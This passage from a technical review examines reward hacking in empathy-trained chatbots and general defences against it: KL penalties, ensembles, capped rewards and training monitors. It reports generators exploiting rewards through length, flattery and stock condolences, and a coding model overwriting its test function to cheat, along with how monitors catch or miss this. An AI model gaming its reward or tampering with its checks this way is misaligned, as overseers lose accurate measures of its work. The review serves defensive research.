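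The classifier rates stock condolences highly, as one of the comparison systems shows. That system was trained on texts with empathy labels, without reinforcement learning. It wrote almost the same reply every time, with a distinct-1 of 0.0001, and answered two of the three sample messages with "I'm sorry to hear that." Its average gain in empathy was still 0.97, higher than PARTNER's after the warm start. A generator could therefore have earned a fair reward from one sentence of sympathy, but people would not have been satisfied with it. When clinical psychology students compared the two systems' replies for specificity, they preferred PARTNER's about 90 percent of the time.

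The students also compared PARTNER's rewrites with rewrites by people trained in clinical psychology, and preferred the human ones 80 to 90 percent of the time for empathy, fluency and specificity. When they preferred PARTNER's version, the human expert had usually left the original reply unchanged.

### Matching a reference reply

EmpRL uses the same three mechanisms but doesn't try to maximise them. Three classifiers, one for each mechanism, rate the level of empathy in a human reply to the same conversation as none, weak or strong. The generator earns its reward by matching those levels:

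empathy reward = exp(−sum of the three cross-entropy losses)

The cross-entropy loss for one mechanism is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the target level. The reward is therefore the product of three probabilities, so it cannot exceed 1.

Suppose the human reply asks a good question but expresses no sympathy or interpretation. If each of the three classifiers gives the generated reply a 90 percent probability of matching the human reply's level, the reward is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.73. Adding "so sorry, so sorry" might reduce the probability of "no emotional reaction" to 5 percent, and the reward would drop to 0.04. When the human reply expresses strong sympathy, extra condolences can help at first. Raising the probability of "strong emotional reaction" from 50 to 95 percent would increase the reward from 0.41 to 0.77, but raising it further to 99 percent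 would add only another 0.03.

Keywords can still be an easy way to reach the target, since the reward doesn't penalise repetition itself. The classifiers also had few examples of strong sympathy to learn from. Only 152 of the 3,084 rated replies in the dataset had a strong emotional reaction, and the team kept a fifth of the dataset for testing. But once a reply has reached the target, more keywords raise the reward very little, and overshooting lowers it a lot. This approach needs a human reply for every training conversation, and it assumes that the human's level of empathy was right.

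Ma and colleagues added a KL penalty with a strength of 0.2 and then tested what each part of the reward contributed. Emp-F1 in the table measures how often the generated replies match the human replies in their levels of empathy. The distinct-2 figures appear to be percentages.

| Version | Perplexity | Distinct-2 | Emp-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| full training | 12.90 | 29.03 | 69.43 |
| no KL penalty | 14.49 | 29.88 | 68.87 |
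| no empathy reward | 12.10 | 25.13 | 65.90 |
| no reinforcement learning | 11.95 | 25.24 | 65.70 |

The version without the KL penalty was trained for only 600 steps instead of 1,600 because its perplexity kept climbing. A reward with a ceiling evidently wasn't enough to make training stable. The diversity figures show no sign of keyword repetition, though, and diversity rose after training on the empathy reward, whereas it fell with PARTNER. This difference is consistent with a fixed target discouraging stock sympathy, but the two systems also differ in their models, tasks and training algorithms.

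### A more accurate scorer that made a worse reward

Echo-N1 provides the best evidence that an empathy reward can fail badly even when its scorer does well in testing. The team compared two scorers trained on the same preferences. One is WorldPM, a 72-billion-parameter reward model that gives each reply a single number. The other is a language model that infers what the user needs, then decides whether the reply is better than a reference reply.

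WorldPM chose the preferred reply in 98.0 percent of test pairs, and the judge in 93.3 percent. On replies from an unfamiliar model, the figures were 78.3 and 69.0 percent. The judge's test was harder because it had to choose correctly with the replies in both orders, but nothing in these results suggested that WorldPM would make a bad reward.

WorldPM failed within a few steps of training, as replies grew to the maximum allowed length regardless of quality. Zhang and colleagues traced this to the preference data, in which the preferred reply was usually the longer one. A manual check confirmed that longer replies often were better, so WorldPM had learned a real pattern but relied on it too much. The Mandarin classifiers may have relied too much on words of sympathy in the same way. Zhang and colleagues don't describe any repetition of particular words in the replies trained with WorldPM.

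The team also tested two remedies on WorldPM itself. Hacking began after about 3,000 training samples when the reward was WorldPM's raw score, and after about 4,000 when it was the probability of beating a reference reply. Turning that probability into a yes-or-no reward also delayed hacking. With a yes-or-no reward, improving a reply that already beats the reference does not raise the reward. If every reply in a group beats the reference, they all receive 1, and an algorithm such as GRPO has nothing to reinforce. But if padding turns a "no" into a "yes", the reward still encourages padding, which is probably why the remedies delayed hacking without preventing it.

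With the trained judge, the reward rose steadily and the replies did not reach the maximum length. This run had several protections. The judge reasoned about the user, compared each reply with a reference and gave a yes-or-no verdict. The run also included the reward for sounding human, so the experiment doesn't show how much the judge's reasoning contributed.

The team had trouble with that second reward too. They first asked leading commercial models whether a reply came from a person, and used the answers as a reward. The reward went up while the generator wrote strange text that the models misclassified as human. The team collected these outputs to test other models as judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 12.5 percent of them correctly, GPT-5 28.1 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 32.3 percent.

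They then trained two judges of their own. One received only the reply and judged 90.6 percent of the difficult outputs correctly, while the other also received the conversation and judged just 31.3 percent correctly. Yet only the second was usable for training. The first caused severe reward hacking, because the generator learned to write natural-sounding replies that made no sense in context. Accuracy on past exploits is evidently a poor guide to whether a judge will resist new ones. The result also suggests that an empathy classifier should take the user's message as input, since a string of condolences may look more acceptable without the message it was supposed to answer.

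### Judges that look for bad writing

PERM uses a separate judge to detect bad writing. Its generator first writes an analysis of the user's situation and then a reply. For the empathy reward, one judge scores how well the analysis captures what the user feels, a second scores how well the reply expresses that understanding, and a third scores, from the user's perspective, how supported the user would feel. The reward is the harmonic mean of the three scores, which is 3 divided by the sum of their reciprocals.

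A harmonic mean limits how far one high score can make up for a low one. With scores of 1, 1 and 0.25, the ordinary average is 0.75, but the harmonic mean is 3 / (1 + 1 + 4), or 0.5. If a reply full of sympathetic phrases got a high score from the second judge but left the user unsupported, it would get a mediocre reward. The first judge scores only the analysis, so keywords in the reply can't raise that score.

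The quality judge, which the team calls the bystander, subtracts up to 0.5 from the reward for wordy, repetitive or overly flattering replies. If it gave the reply in the example a score of 0.25 out of 1, the penalty would be 0.5 × (1 − 0.25), or 0.375, and the total reward would fall from 0.5 to about 0.13. Replies longer than 768 tokens also lose 0.001 for every extra token.

When the team trained without the bystander penalty, the replies became ingratiating. On EQ-Bench3, an emotional-intelligence benchmark scored by an LLM judge, warmth rose from 12.7 to 13.1 out of 20 and demonstrated empathy from 14.3 to 14.6, but the overall score fell from 66.6 to 64.9 out of 100.

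The exact strength of the penalty made little difference to the overall score, which was 66.2 when the bystander's weight was 0.1, 66.6 at 0.5 and 66.4 at 1. During training, however, the highest weight made the generator cautious and slowed its gains in empathy. Wang and colleagues removed each empathy judge in turn but didn't compare the harmonic mean with an ordinary average, so the harmonic mean's contribution is unknown.

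PERM's bystander judge can recognise many forms of repetition, including synonyms that a count of repeated words would miss. But it is a language model, so a generator might learn to exploit it too. All four judges use the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so they may miss the same faults.

PEER has a more mechanical defence. Its generator writes three reasoning steps before each reply and gets 0.5 points for each correct step, 0.5 for a reply at least as good as the reference, and 1 for following the required format. The reply itself can therefore earn only half a point out of three. The team set the KL penalty to zero and noticed that replies became increasingly repetitive late in training, so it began dividing the reward by two factors:

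adjusted reward = reward / [(1 + τ × similarity to the conversation so far) × (1 + τ × similarity to the other sampled replies)]

The setting τ is close to 0 for very short texts, so that ordinary greetings don't lose points, and close to 1 for longer ones. A reply that would earn the full 3 points gets an adjusted reward of about 0.93 if both similarities are 0.8, and 1.78 if both are 0.3.

This rule discourages stock replies but is poorly suited to preventing keyword repetition within a reply. It compares whole texts, so if one sample were a string of keywords unlike the other three samples, its reward would be reduced less than theirs. If all four samples were equally repetitive and equally similar to one another, the rule would divide their rewards by the same number, and GRPO's rescaling would cancel the division.

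The diversity results depend on the measure. Two LLM judges scored the generator's diversity at 62.6 after supervised training, 67.9 after reinforcement learning and 78.5 with the similarity rule. Self-BLEU-2, which measures shared wording between replies and is lower when they are more varied, barely changed, at 0.064, 0.064 and 0.062. The rule may have changed what the replies did more than the words they used, or the judges may have been responding to a general improvement. The safety score fell from 96.3 to 91.6 when the team added the rule. Wang and colleagues don't explain the drop, but a developer of a therapy chatbot should check for the same effect.

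### A simulated user's mood as the reward

RLVER uses a simulated user in place of a judge that scores a single reply. A language model plays the user, who has a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply, the model reasons about how the user would feel and updates an emotion score from 0 to 100. The conversation lasts up to ten turns, and the reward is the final emotion score divided by 100.

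A reward for a whole conversation could discourage repetition that a score for one reply would miss, because the simulated user can show annoyance when the same condolence appears a fourth time. Wang and colleagues also vary the simulated users so that the generator can't succeed by suiting only one user's preferences. They call the reward verifiable and present it as an alternative to opaque learned reward models. However, a language model still judges the text to produce the score, and a generator could find wording that this particular model rates highly.

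The team trained some versions to write out their reasoning before each reply and others to answer directly. The direct versions tended to settle on safe lines such as "I'm here for you". With PPO, the direct version scored 61.7 on the team's main benchmark, and the reasoning version scored 79.2. The stock phrases therefore earned a moderate reward, and reasoning helped the generator find better replies.

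The researchers argue that their chatbot didn't succeed by writing longer replies or using more keywords. Their evidence on length is fairly good, because the best version's replies were at first shorter than its counterpart's and grew only after its emotion scores were already higher. Their evidence on keywords is weaker. An LLM labelled the supportive strategies in each reply, such as praise or deep empathy, and the researchers calculated how much the simulated user's emotion changed when the chatbot used each one. They found that strategies such as letting the user vent became both more frequent and more effective. But they measured effectiveness by the simulated user's emotion, so a chatbot that had learned which phrases improve that emotion would also pass this test. Counting repeated words and phrases would have been a more direct check.

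A stricter simulated user, which reveals less about its feelings and accepts fewer of the chatbot's approaches, gives a partial test of how far the improvement carries over. The chatbot that had scored 79.2 with the ordinary user scored 59.6 with the stricter one. Some decline is natural with a more difficult user, and the team gives no score for the untrained model in this setting, so it is hard to say how much of the original gain survived. Training with the stricter user produced a chatbot that scored lower with both users, getting 44.7 with the strict one and 66.4 with the ordinary one.

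### When the reward is also the test

Several of these systems were evaluated with the measure used to train them. The classifier that supplied PARTNER's reward also measured its gain in empathy, and the classifiers behind EmpRL's reward are also used to calculate its Emp-F1. In RLVER, DeepSeek-V3 plays the simulated user in both training and the main benchmark. In Echo-N1, a milder case, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the graded replies used to train the empathy judge, wrote the reference replies and scored the finished chatbot.

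Such a result shows that training optimised the reward, but it can't reveal reward hacking. If a generator learned to repeat words that the classifier scores highly, the reported empathy would rise with the reward. The Mandarin team might have recorded high empathy scores for the repetitive text it rejected.

A therapy chatbot built on GPT-2 in 2025 was trained with a reward for emotion accuracy, and its accuracy reached 99.34 percent. Its BLEU score was 0.0111 on a scale from 0 to 1, so its replies had almost no wording in common with the human ones. Neither score shows whether the replies were good, because a good reply can use entirely different words from the human one, and a reply could hit the right emotion with a few well-chosen words and say nothing useful.

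Measures not used in training usually show smaller gains. Reinforcement learning more than doubled PARTNER's empathy gain but raised its BLEU score against the experts' rewrites only from 0.128 to 0.139. *PERM* provides a more informative comparison because it trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a PARTNER-style reward and tested it on EQ-Bench3. Warmth rose from 10.4 to 11.2, but the overall score fell from 60.1 to 59.7. The reward seems to have made the model sound warmer without making it more capable in emotional situations.

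The same comparison included the released RLVER model, which began as the same Qwen model. RLVER training had raised the model's score from 13.3 to 79.2 on RLVER's own benchmark, but its overall score on EQ-Bench3 rose only from 60.1 to 61.8. The two benchmarks test different things, and the PERM team had an interest in its own system winning. Even so, the difference is large enough that the gain on RLVER's benchmark looks like a poor estimate of how much the model's general emotional intelligence improved.

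Human judges are the obvious alternative, but to show what an empathy reward contributes, they need to compare the trained generator with the same generator before training, or with a version that lacks one component. EmpRL's three judges did not know which system had written which reply, but they never saw replies from the model before reinforcement learning. They rated EmpRL's empathy at 3.73 out of 5, against 4.19 for ChatGPT and 3.20 for a fine-tuned Llama 3, and the differences could come from the underlying models. PEER's annotators did compare it with Qwen3-VL, the model it started from, but not with the versions trained without reinforcement learning or without the similarity rule, so their judgments reflect the combined effect of all of PEER's training.

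The human comparisons for PARTNER and PERM are more useful. When judging empathy, the psychology students preferred the full PARTNER to the versions without the coherence or mutual information rewards about 55 percent of the time, so those two rewards made a small difference. In PERM's study, participants favoured the trained model over the untrained one in 62.5 percent of cases from the dataset used for training, with a margin of error of about 10 points. No human study compared PERM with and without its bystander, so the evidence that the bystander prevents fawning comes entirely from language models.

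### Which exploits appeared

None of the six teams describes the strings of keywords and empathetic terms that the Mandarin team saw. PEER comes closest, reporting repetition that grew late in training, but what repeated were patterns of response, and the remedy compares replies with each other. RLVER's stock reassurance is a similar problem. Echo-N1's generator exploited length, and PERM's exploited flattery. PARTNER and EmpRL report no exploit.

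The finished PARTNER and EmpRL systems were probably free of gross keyword repetition. People read samples from both, and EmpRL's replies averaged 4.21 out of 5 for fluency. Either system could still have overused sympathetic phrases that seemed natural in a single reply. The results are weak evidence that the guards prevented repetition, because neither team tested the setup that failed in the Mandarin case, with a reward to maximise and the main fluency guard removed.

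Keyword repetition may work poorly in the newer systems. Their generators write fluently before reinforcement learning begins, and an LLM judge that compares a reply with a good reference would probably give "sorry, pain, sorry, hospital" a low score. The remaining exploits are features that a judge might score highly even when they don't improve the reply, such as a longer answer, a warmer tone or a familiar reassurance.

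Agreement can also be mistaken for quality, and it is hard to detect from wording because a chatbot can tell users what they want to hear in varied, fluent and apparently caring language. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) measured this sycophancy alongside empathy in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. Instructing models to be warm raised their empathy scores, but even with the most effective prompt, GPT-4o-mini gave the sycophantic answer in 89.0 percent of test cases and Llama 3.1 in 77.2 percent.

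Supervised training on warm replies had a similar result. It raised Llama's score on a counselling benchmark from 3.47 to 4.28, but the share of answers that resisted sycophancy barely changed, from 3.7 to 3.6 percent. The warm tone did not obviously cause the model's other weaknesses, because training on the original versions of the same conversations, without added warmth, lowered Llama's score on a truthfulness test by 9 points, just as training on the warm versions did.

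Shi and colleagues had more success when they matched the tone to the task. Their second training set used warm replies for emotional support, professional ones for medical questions, and firm ones when the user pressed the model to agree. The share of Llama's answers that resisted sycophancy rose from 3.7 percent to a still low 9.6 percent, the largest improvement in any of their supervised experiments.

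## Experiments on general defences against reward hacking

The Mandarin chatbot's repetition penalty and PERM's bystander judge target faults that their designers could describe. General defences need only a loose description of the fault, or none. They limit how far training can move the generator, make the reward harder to exploit, or flag suspicious replies during training. Most experiments on them trained general assistants, summarisers or programming models, and only one used a counselling reward. None measured keyword repetition under an empathy classifier, so any conclusion about it is an inference from how each defence works.

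### How true quality rises and falls

Measuring over-optimisation directly would mean paying people to rate replies at many points in a training run. To avoid this expense, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons between replies, then trained a generator on one proxy at a time and scored its replies with the gold model.

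The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. The researchers relate the gold score to a distance d between the generator and its starting model. This distance is the square root of the KL divergence, the average log-probability difference that a KL penalty charges for. For reinforcement learning, their formula is:

gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

The starting model scores zero, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. A larger α means faster early gains, and a larger β means an earlier decline. The score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Without a KL penalty, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so a run that peaked at step 1,000 would have lost all its gains by about step 2,700.

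Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the decline. A larger generator did not, since generators with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance. Replacing the Mandarin chatbot's GPT-2 with a stronger model would therefore not make its empathy classifier safer to optimise, although the stronger model might exploit it differently. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. The Mandarin classifier had only 1,100 rated texts, which were enough for high accuracy on a narrow set of messages but may have been too few for it to stay accurate under much optimisation.

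Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculate how this room grows with the amount of data. They prove that:

gain in true quality ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

σ is the spread of true quality among possible replies, K is the KL divergence that developers allow, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible replies that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, allowing more divergence can't raise the limit on quality. If p is 1, the logarithm is 7.7 for 1,100 comparisons and 13.3 for 300,000, so about 270 times as much data would raise the limit by only 31 percent. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the predicted relationship accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation. Empathy ratings of single texts aren't comparisons, so the figures for 1,100 are only a rough guide to the Mandarin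 case.

A weakness of both experiments is that the gold model is also a learned scorer. If it scored repeated condolences as highly as the proxy did, the curve would show the repetition as an improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that similarities between reward models may make their setup unrepresentative.

Some methods train a generator directly on pairs of better and worse replies, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits these methods. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

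### Early stopping and KL penalties

Early stopping ends a run near its peak. A KL penalty penalises distance from the starting model, and Gao and colleagues found that it had much the same effect as early stopping. At any given distance, runs with and without the penalty had about the same gold score, though the score settled sooner with the penalty. The penalty also raised the proxy score at each distance, widening the gap between apparent and true quality. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings, and Lambert writes that a higher KL penalty does reduce over-optimisation at a given distance.

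In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) increased the strength of a KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.1. The proxy reward fell, but an LLM judge preferred the trained model's answers more often. Either account could explain this, because the run with the weaker penalty may have trained past its peak.

The counselling experiment by Baldo and colleagues shows how much early stopping can help a current model. Keeping the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from the run without penalties would have achieved about two thirds of the gain that the penalties produced late in training, both in the MindEval score and in the grade for natural, unformulaic replies.

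The reward kept rising throughout training, so finding the best checkpoint required MindEval. Lambert reproduces a chart from an earlier experiment that suggests an easier way to tell when to stop. Researchers split a set of preferences in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used only the first model to train the generator. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in the first model's score no longer raised the second's. But two empathy classifiers trained on halves of the same ratings would probably both favour words of sympathy, so a count of repeated words would be a better stopping signal.

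Early stopping and KL penalties do not change which texts the reward scores highly. If keyword repetition develops gradually, early stopping would prevent severe cases, but the saved checkpoint could still repeat keywords more than the starting model did. A strong KL penalty can keep repetition rare in theory, but the translation model that Pang and colleagues trained on BLEURT kept repeating itself under large KL penalties.

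A newer method restricts the direction in which training changes the model, rather than how far the model moves. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, found that the main direction of the parameter updates shifted much more in runs that exploited a shortcut than in clean runs. They confined each update to directions taken from a clean reference. On mathematical problems, this delayed exploitation of the shortcut and better preserved performance. An empathy project would first need a clean reference, perhaps from the early steps of training, before repetition became common.

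### Rare texts with extreme rewards

A KL penalty can also fail because of how a reward's errors are distributed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats a reward as true quality plus an error. An error is light-tailed if its extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast, and heavy-tailed if they become rare more slowly.

Suppose the generator occasionally writes a text with a very high reward, just often enough to raise its average reward by 1. If that text has a reward of 100, it has to appear in only 1 percent of replies. The table shows the KL divergence this requires when the starting model's chance of writing a text with reward t is 1/t² (heavy-tailed) or e^−t (light-tailed).

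| Reward of the text | Share of replies needed | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.0008 | 1.00 |

When the reward errors are heavy-tailed, the KL divergence needed for a given gain in average reward shrinks towards zero as the text becomes more extreme. The generator can then reach an enormous average reward with almost no KL penalty while nearly all its replies stay the same, so true quality need not improve. When the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the researchers prove that weakening the penalty lets true quality rise without limit, provided that quality itself has no upper limit. They doubt that errors are independent in practice. They aren't independent in keyword repetition, because the most overrated replies are also bad ones.

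Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models produce heavy-tailed scores, using 30,000 random strings and 16,000 texts written by a language model. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, though one was ambiguous. The researchers also searched for strings that one reward model scored unusually highly. Writing the best of these in 1 percent of replies would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of about 13.

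Nobody seems to have run such a test on an empathy classifier. Scattered keywords probably produce a light-tailed reward distribution, since each extra "sorry" makes a text much less likely under the starting model and adds a limited amount to the logit. Loops could be worse, because a phrase becomes easier to predict as it repeats. A loop of 20 condolences may be almost as likely as a loop of ten. If the logit kept rising with each copy, very high rewards would be more common than in a light-tailed distribution, at least up to the maximum reply length. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward rules out this kind of failure.

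### Discriminators that compare replies with human ones

A discriminator is a classifier trained to tell human replies from generated ones. Developers add its "human" score to the reward and retrain it as the generator changes. This rewards the generator for replies that resemble human ones, whereas a KL penalty penalises it for diverging from its starting model.

An ideal discriminator that sees equal numbers of both kinds gives each text these log odds of being human:

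log odds = log(probability among human replies) − log(probability under the generator)

The average of this quantity over the generator's replies is the negative of the KL divergence from human writing, so adding it to the reward amounts to a KL penalty with human replies as the reference. If one in 100 generated replies were a string of keywords, but only one in a million human replies were, those strings would lose about 9 points before weighting.

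The comparison also detects repetition across replies, which a penalty on repeated words does not. Suppose 10 percent of human replies and 60 percent of generated ones open with "I'm so sorry to hear that". Based on that feature alone, each generated reply with this opening would lose 1.8 points.

Real discriminators are imperfect, and Gao and colleagues count fixed ones among the learned models that training can over-optimise. Echo-N1's generator, for example, exploited a similar judge of human-likeness. Regular retraining should help, but there appear to be no published tests of a retrained discriminator against keyword repetition. Such a discriminator would probably detect keyword strings easily, but it would need a good supply of human replies to similar messages. It would also pull the generator towards ordinary human replies, which are not always very empathetic.

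### Ensembles and averaged reward models

An ensemble uses several reward models in the hope that they make different mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining their scores: taking the average, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average so that disagreement between the models lowers the reward.

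The table applies these rules to invented scores from five empathy classifiers. All five give a plain reply a 3. One classifier penalises the repetition in the first stuffed example, but none does in the second.

| Combined reward | Plain reply (3, 3, 3, 3, 3) | Stuffed reply (6, 5, 5, 4, 0) | Stuffed reply (6, 5, 5, 4, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| average | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| lowest score | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| average − 0.5 × variance | 3 | 1.8 | 4.8 |

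The two cautious rules rank the plain reply higher if even one of the five classifiers disagrees with the rest. None of the rules help if all five make the same mistake.

Coste and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter generator on five small reward models that differed only in their random seeds. A larger reward model served as the true judge, and they mislabelled a quarter of the preferences to imitate human disagreement. With PPO, cautious rules for combining the five models' scores reduced over-optimisation, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of quality. With a single reward model, eliminating over-optimisation required a penalty of 0.2, which was 20 times larger and significantly reduced performance.

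Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences and reached a less hopeful conclusion. Their reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar text but disagreed more and more about the generator's output as training went on. Models trained separately from scratch disagreed most and made the best ensembles. In one test, the team sampled 64 summaries and kept the one with the highest score. That summary beat the starting model's summary 90 percent of the time when such an ensemble did the scoring, and 85.3 percent of the time when a single model did.

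All the members of the ensemble still shared some errors. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected replies were lists. After the assistant was trained on the ensemble, about half its replies were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensemble members tend to disagree about borderline examples but can all be wrong about text far from their training data.

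An ensemble is unlikely to prevent keyword repetition, because all its classifiers would learn from the same ratings, which lack keyword-stuffed examples. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) states the general result that a larger ensemble removes independent errors but converges on whatever bias its members share.

Versions that need less compute have the same limitation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives one reward model three outputs instead of running three models, and reports similar quality. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averages the parameters of several reward models, so only one model has to run during training. The averaged model gives a single score that doesn't show whether the original models disagreed, so the cautious rules can't be used.

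### Rewards with a ceiling

Fu and colleagues recommend a reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), subtracts the score of a reference reply and passes the difference through a sigmoid, a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

reward = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of the reply − score of the reference)))

They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO and compared PAR with several other defences. The table shows how often an LLM judge preferred each trained model's answers to the starting model's, after adjusting for length.

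| Defence | Win rate | Answer length, relative to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1% | 2.2 |
| clipping the reward to a range around its running average | 0.0% | 3.4 |
| separating length from quality (ODIN) | 0.0% | 4.1 |
| averaging reward models (WARM) | 60.7% | 1.2 |
| rescaling by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1.3 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1.3 |

The undefended run collapsed almost completely, so this was a severe test. Clipping also failed, so limiting the reward was evidently not enough. One likely reason is that the clipping range followed the running average, so the ceiling rose with the scores. The results come from one model and one dataset, and the team was testing its own method. In further experiments, PAR helped less with GRPO than with PPO. The researchers attribute the difference to the extra model that PPO trains to predict rewards, which becomes unstable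 when rewards are very large.

PAR would weaken the incentive to repeat keywords but not remove it. In the earlier worked example, a second "sorry" added 0.9 to the empathy logit and a third added 0.5. If the reference scores the same as the reply with one "sorry", PAR reduces these gains to 0.21 and 0.09. Raising the logit from 6 to 9 points above the reference would add only about 0.002. Extending a long string of keywords would therefore add almost no reward, but the first one or two repeats would still increase it.

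A ceiling also makes a repetition penalty easier to set. In this example, a penalty of 0.25 per repeat is enough to make a single "sorry" the best choice, whereas the raw logit required more than 0.9. Since the sigmoid never rises by more than a quarter of the increase in its input, developers can calculate a safe penalty from the largest gain per repeat they measure. Echo-N1's yes-or-no reward is an extreme form of the same idea, and it delayed the exploitation of a reward model but did not prevent it.

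### Separating quality from length and style

If a reward model relies on a superficial feature, developers can try to remove that feature from the score. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) describes two methods for this. ODIN trains a reward model with two outputs, one that follows length and one kept separate from it, and uses only the second in the reward. InfoRM limits how much information about a reply reaches the score, so that irrelevant details are more likely to drop out. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) describes a third method, RRM, which builds additional training pairs to separate features that suit the prompt from artefacts that appear regardless of the prompt.

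The generator trained with ODIN gave the longest answers in the comparison by Fu and colleagues, although length was the only feature ODIN was meant to neutralise. The generator probably reached lengths at which the separation of length from quality, learned from ordinary answers, no longer held. A version of ODIN for repetition would have even fewer examples to learn from, because repetitive text is rare in the ratings.

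*Alignment Tampering* (2026) tests InfoRM, WARM and RRM on preference data that favours biased replies. Under PPO, the share of biased replies rose with all three, and fastest with WARM. All three reward models gave biased replies higher scores than unbiased ones, so none had separated the bias from quality. Words of sympathy would be at least as hard to separate from empathy, since they often belong in an empathetic reply.

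RRM's idea may still help with one part of the Mandarin problem. Condolences that fit any message don't depend on the prompt, so training pairs that reward a specific reply over a generic one could lower the score for such condolences. The pairs wouldn't lower the score for topical keywords copied from the user's message, because those depend on the prompt.

### Fresh labels and adversarial training

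Developers can also ask people to rate the generator's latest replies and retrain the reward model on the results. If the generator had begun to repeat keywords, the new ratings would include low scores for repetitive replies, which the original ratings lacked.

Gao and colleagues use their curve to estimate the benefit. If training covers the same total distance d in k equal stages, with a new proxy for each, the gold score increases by β × d × log k. At the distance where a single run would peak, four stages would give about 2.4 times the gain of that run. This calculated rather than experimental result assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues expect it to become inaccurate when the stages are very short.

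Baldo and colleagues' repaired reward model is the nearest test on a current model, although its new labels came from the list of penalties and the old reward model's scores. The repair did not stop the hacking, even though the new pairs made up about a third of the enlarged training set. Test-set accuracy was 78.5 percent before the repair and 78.6 percent after, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed any change. The team tried only one round of repair, and further rounds might have done better.

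The same team tried giving the reward model more context. The counsellor wrote up to four replies in a conversation with a simulated patient, and the reward model scored each reply based on the conversation so far. In principle, it could then penalise a counsellor who began every turn with "Okay". But the MindEval score again rose and then declined while the reward kept climbing. Some of the old faults returned, including asking several questions in one reply. Giving the reward model the earlier replies doesn't teach it to penalise repetition if the preference data contains few conversations with a repetitive counsellor.

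Adversarial training aims to find a reward model's mistakes before the generator does. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) presents Adv-RM, which searches for low-quality replies that reward models score highly and adds them to the training data. This made later reinforcement learning more stable and improved its results, but required about three times as much computation as standard training. Adv-RM uses an ensemble of reward models to identify bad replies, so it can miss those that every member scores highly.

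A search against an empathy classifier would almost certainly turn up strings of sympathetic words. The hard part is recognising them as mistakes. Adv-RM might miss this most obvious exploit if every classifier in the ensemble gave the strings high scores, but a person reading a sample of the results would spot it within minutes. For a small project, having people label the results of such a search is probably the best use of a limited rating budget.

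### Monitors that penalise or discard replies

A monitor checks replies during training and flags suspected exploits. Developers can then subtract a penalty from a flagged reply's reward or discard the reply so that it has no effect on the update. A benchmark from 2025 compares the two options on programming problems. The model, Qwen3-4B, could earn the reward by solving a problem or by overwriting the function that tested its solution. Without a defence, it learned to overwrite the function within about 100 steps and ended up cheating on 79 percent of test problems.

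With a perfect monitor, penalising flagged replies reduced cheating to about zero, and discarding them reduced it to 0.9 percent. Both methods produced models that solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. With discarding, tampering with the test function remained common because the monitor did not flag replies that tampered but also solved the problem. Keyword repetition could spread in the same way if a monitor discarded only obvious cases, since replies with two or three extra words of sympathy would still earn high rewards.

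The benchmark also includes imperfect monitors, and their accuracy alone was a poor guide to how well they prevented cheating. One was a probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. It was right about 80 percent of the time during training, and penalties based on it prevented cheating in all three runs. Another monitor flipped the correct verdict at random 10 percent of the time. With penalties based on it, one run in three learned to cheat, and the average cheating rate was 15 percent. An LLM judge was right only about half the time during training but caught 85 to 95 percent of the cheating. Penalties based on its verdicts still kept the model from learning to cheat, although the model learned less about programming because many honest solutions lost points too. When the team used the same judge to discard replies, two runs in three learned to cheat.

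The failed run with 90 percent accuracy shows how to size a penalty. A successful cheat earned 3.5 points, a wrong answer in the correct format earned 0.5, and the penalty was 3. With nine cheats in ten caught, cheating earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 points on average, which was still more than a wrong answer. The penalty would have had to exceed 3.33. In general:

penalty > reward gained by the exploit / share of exploits caught

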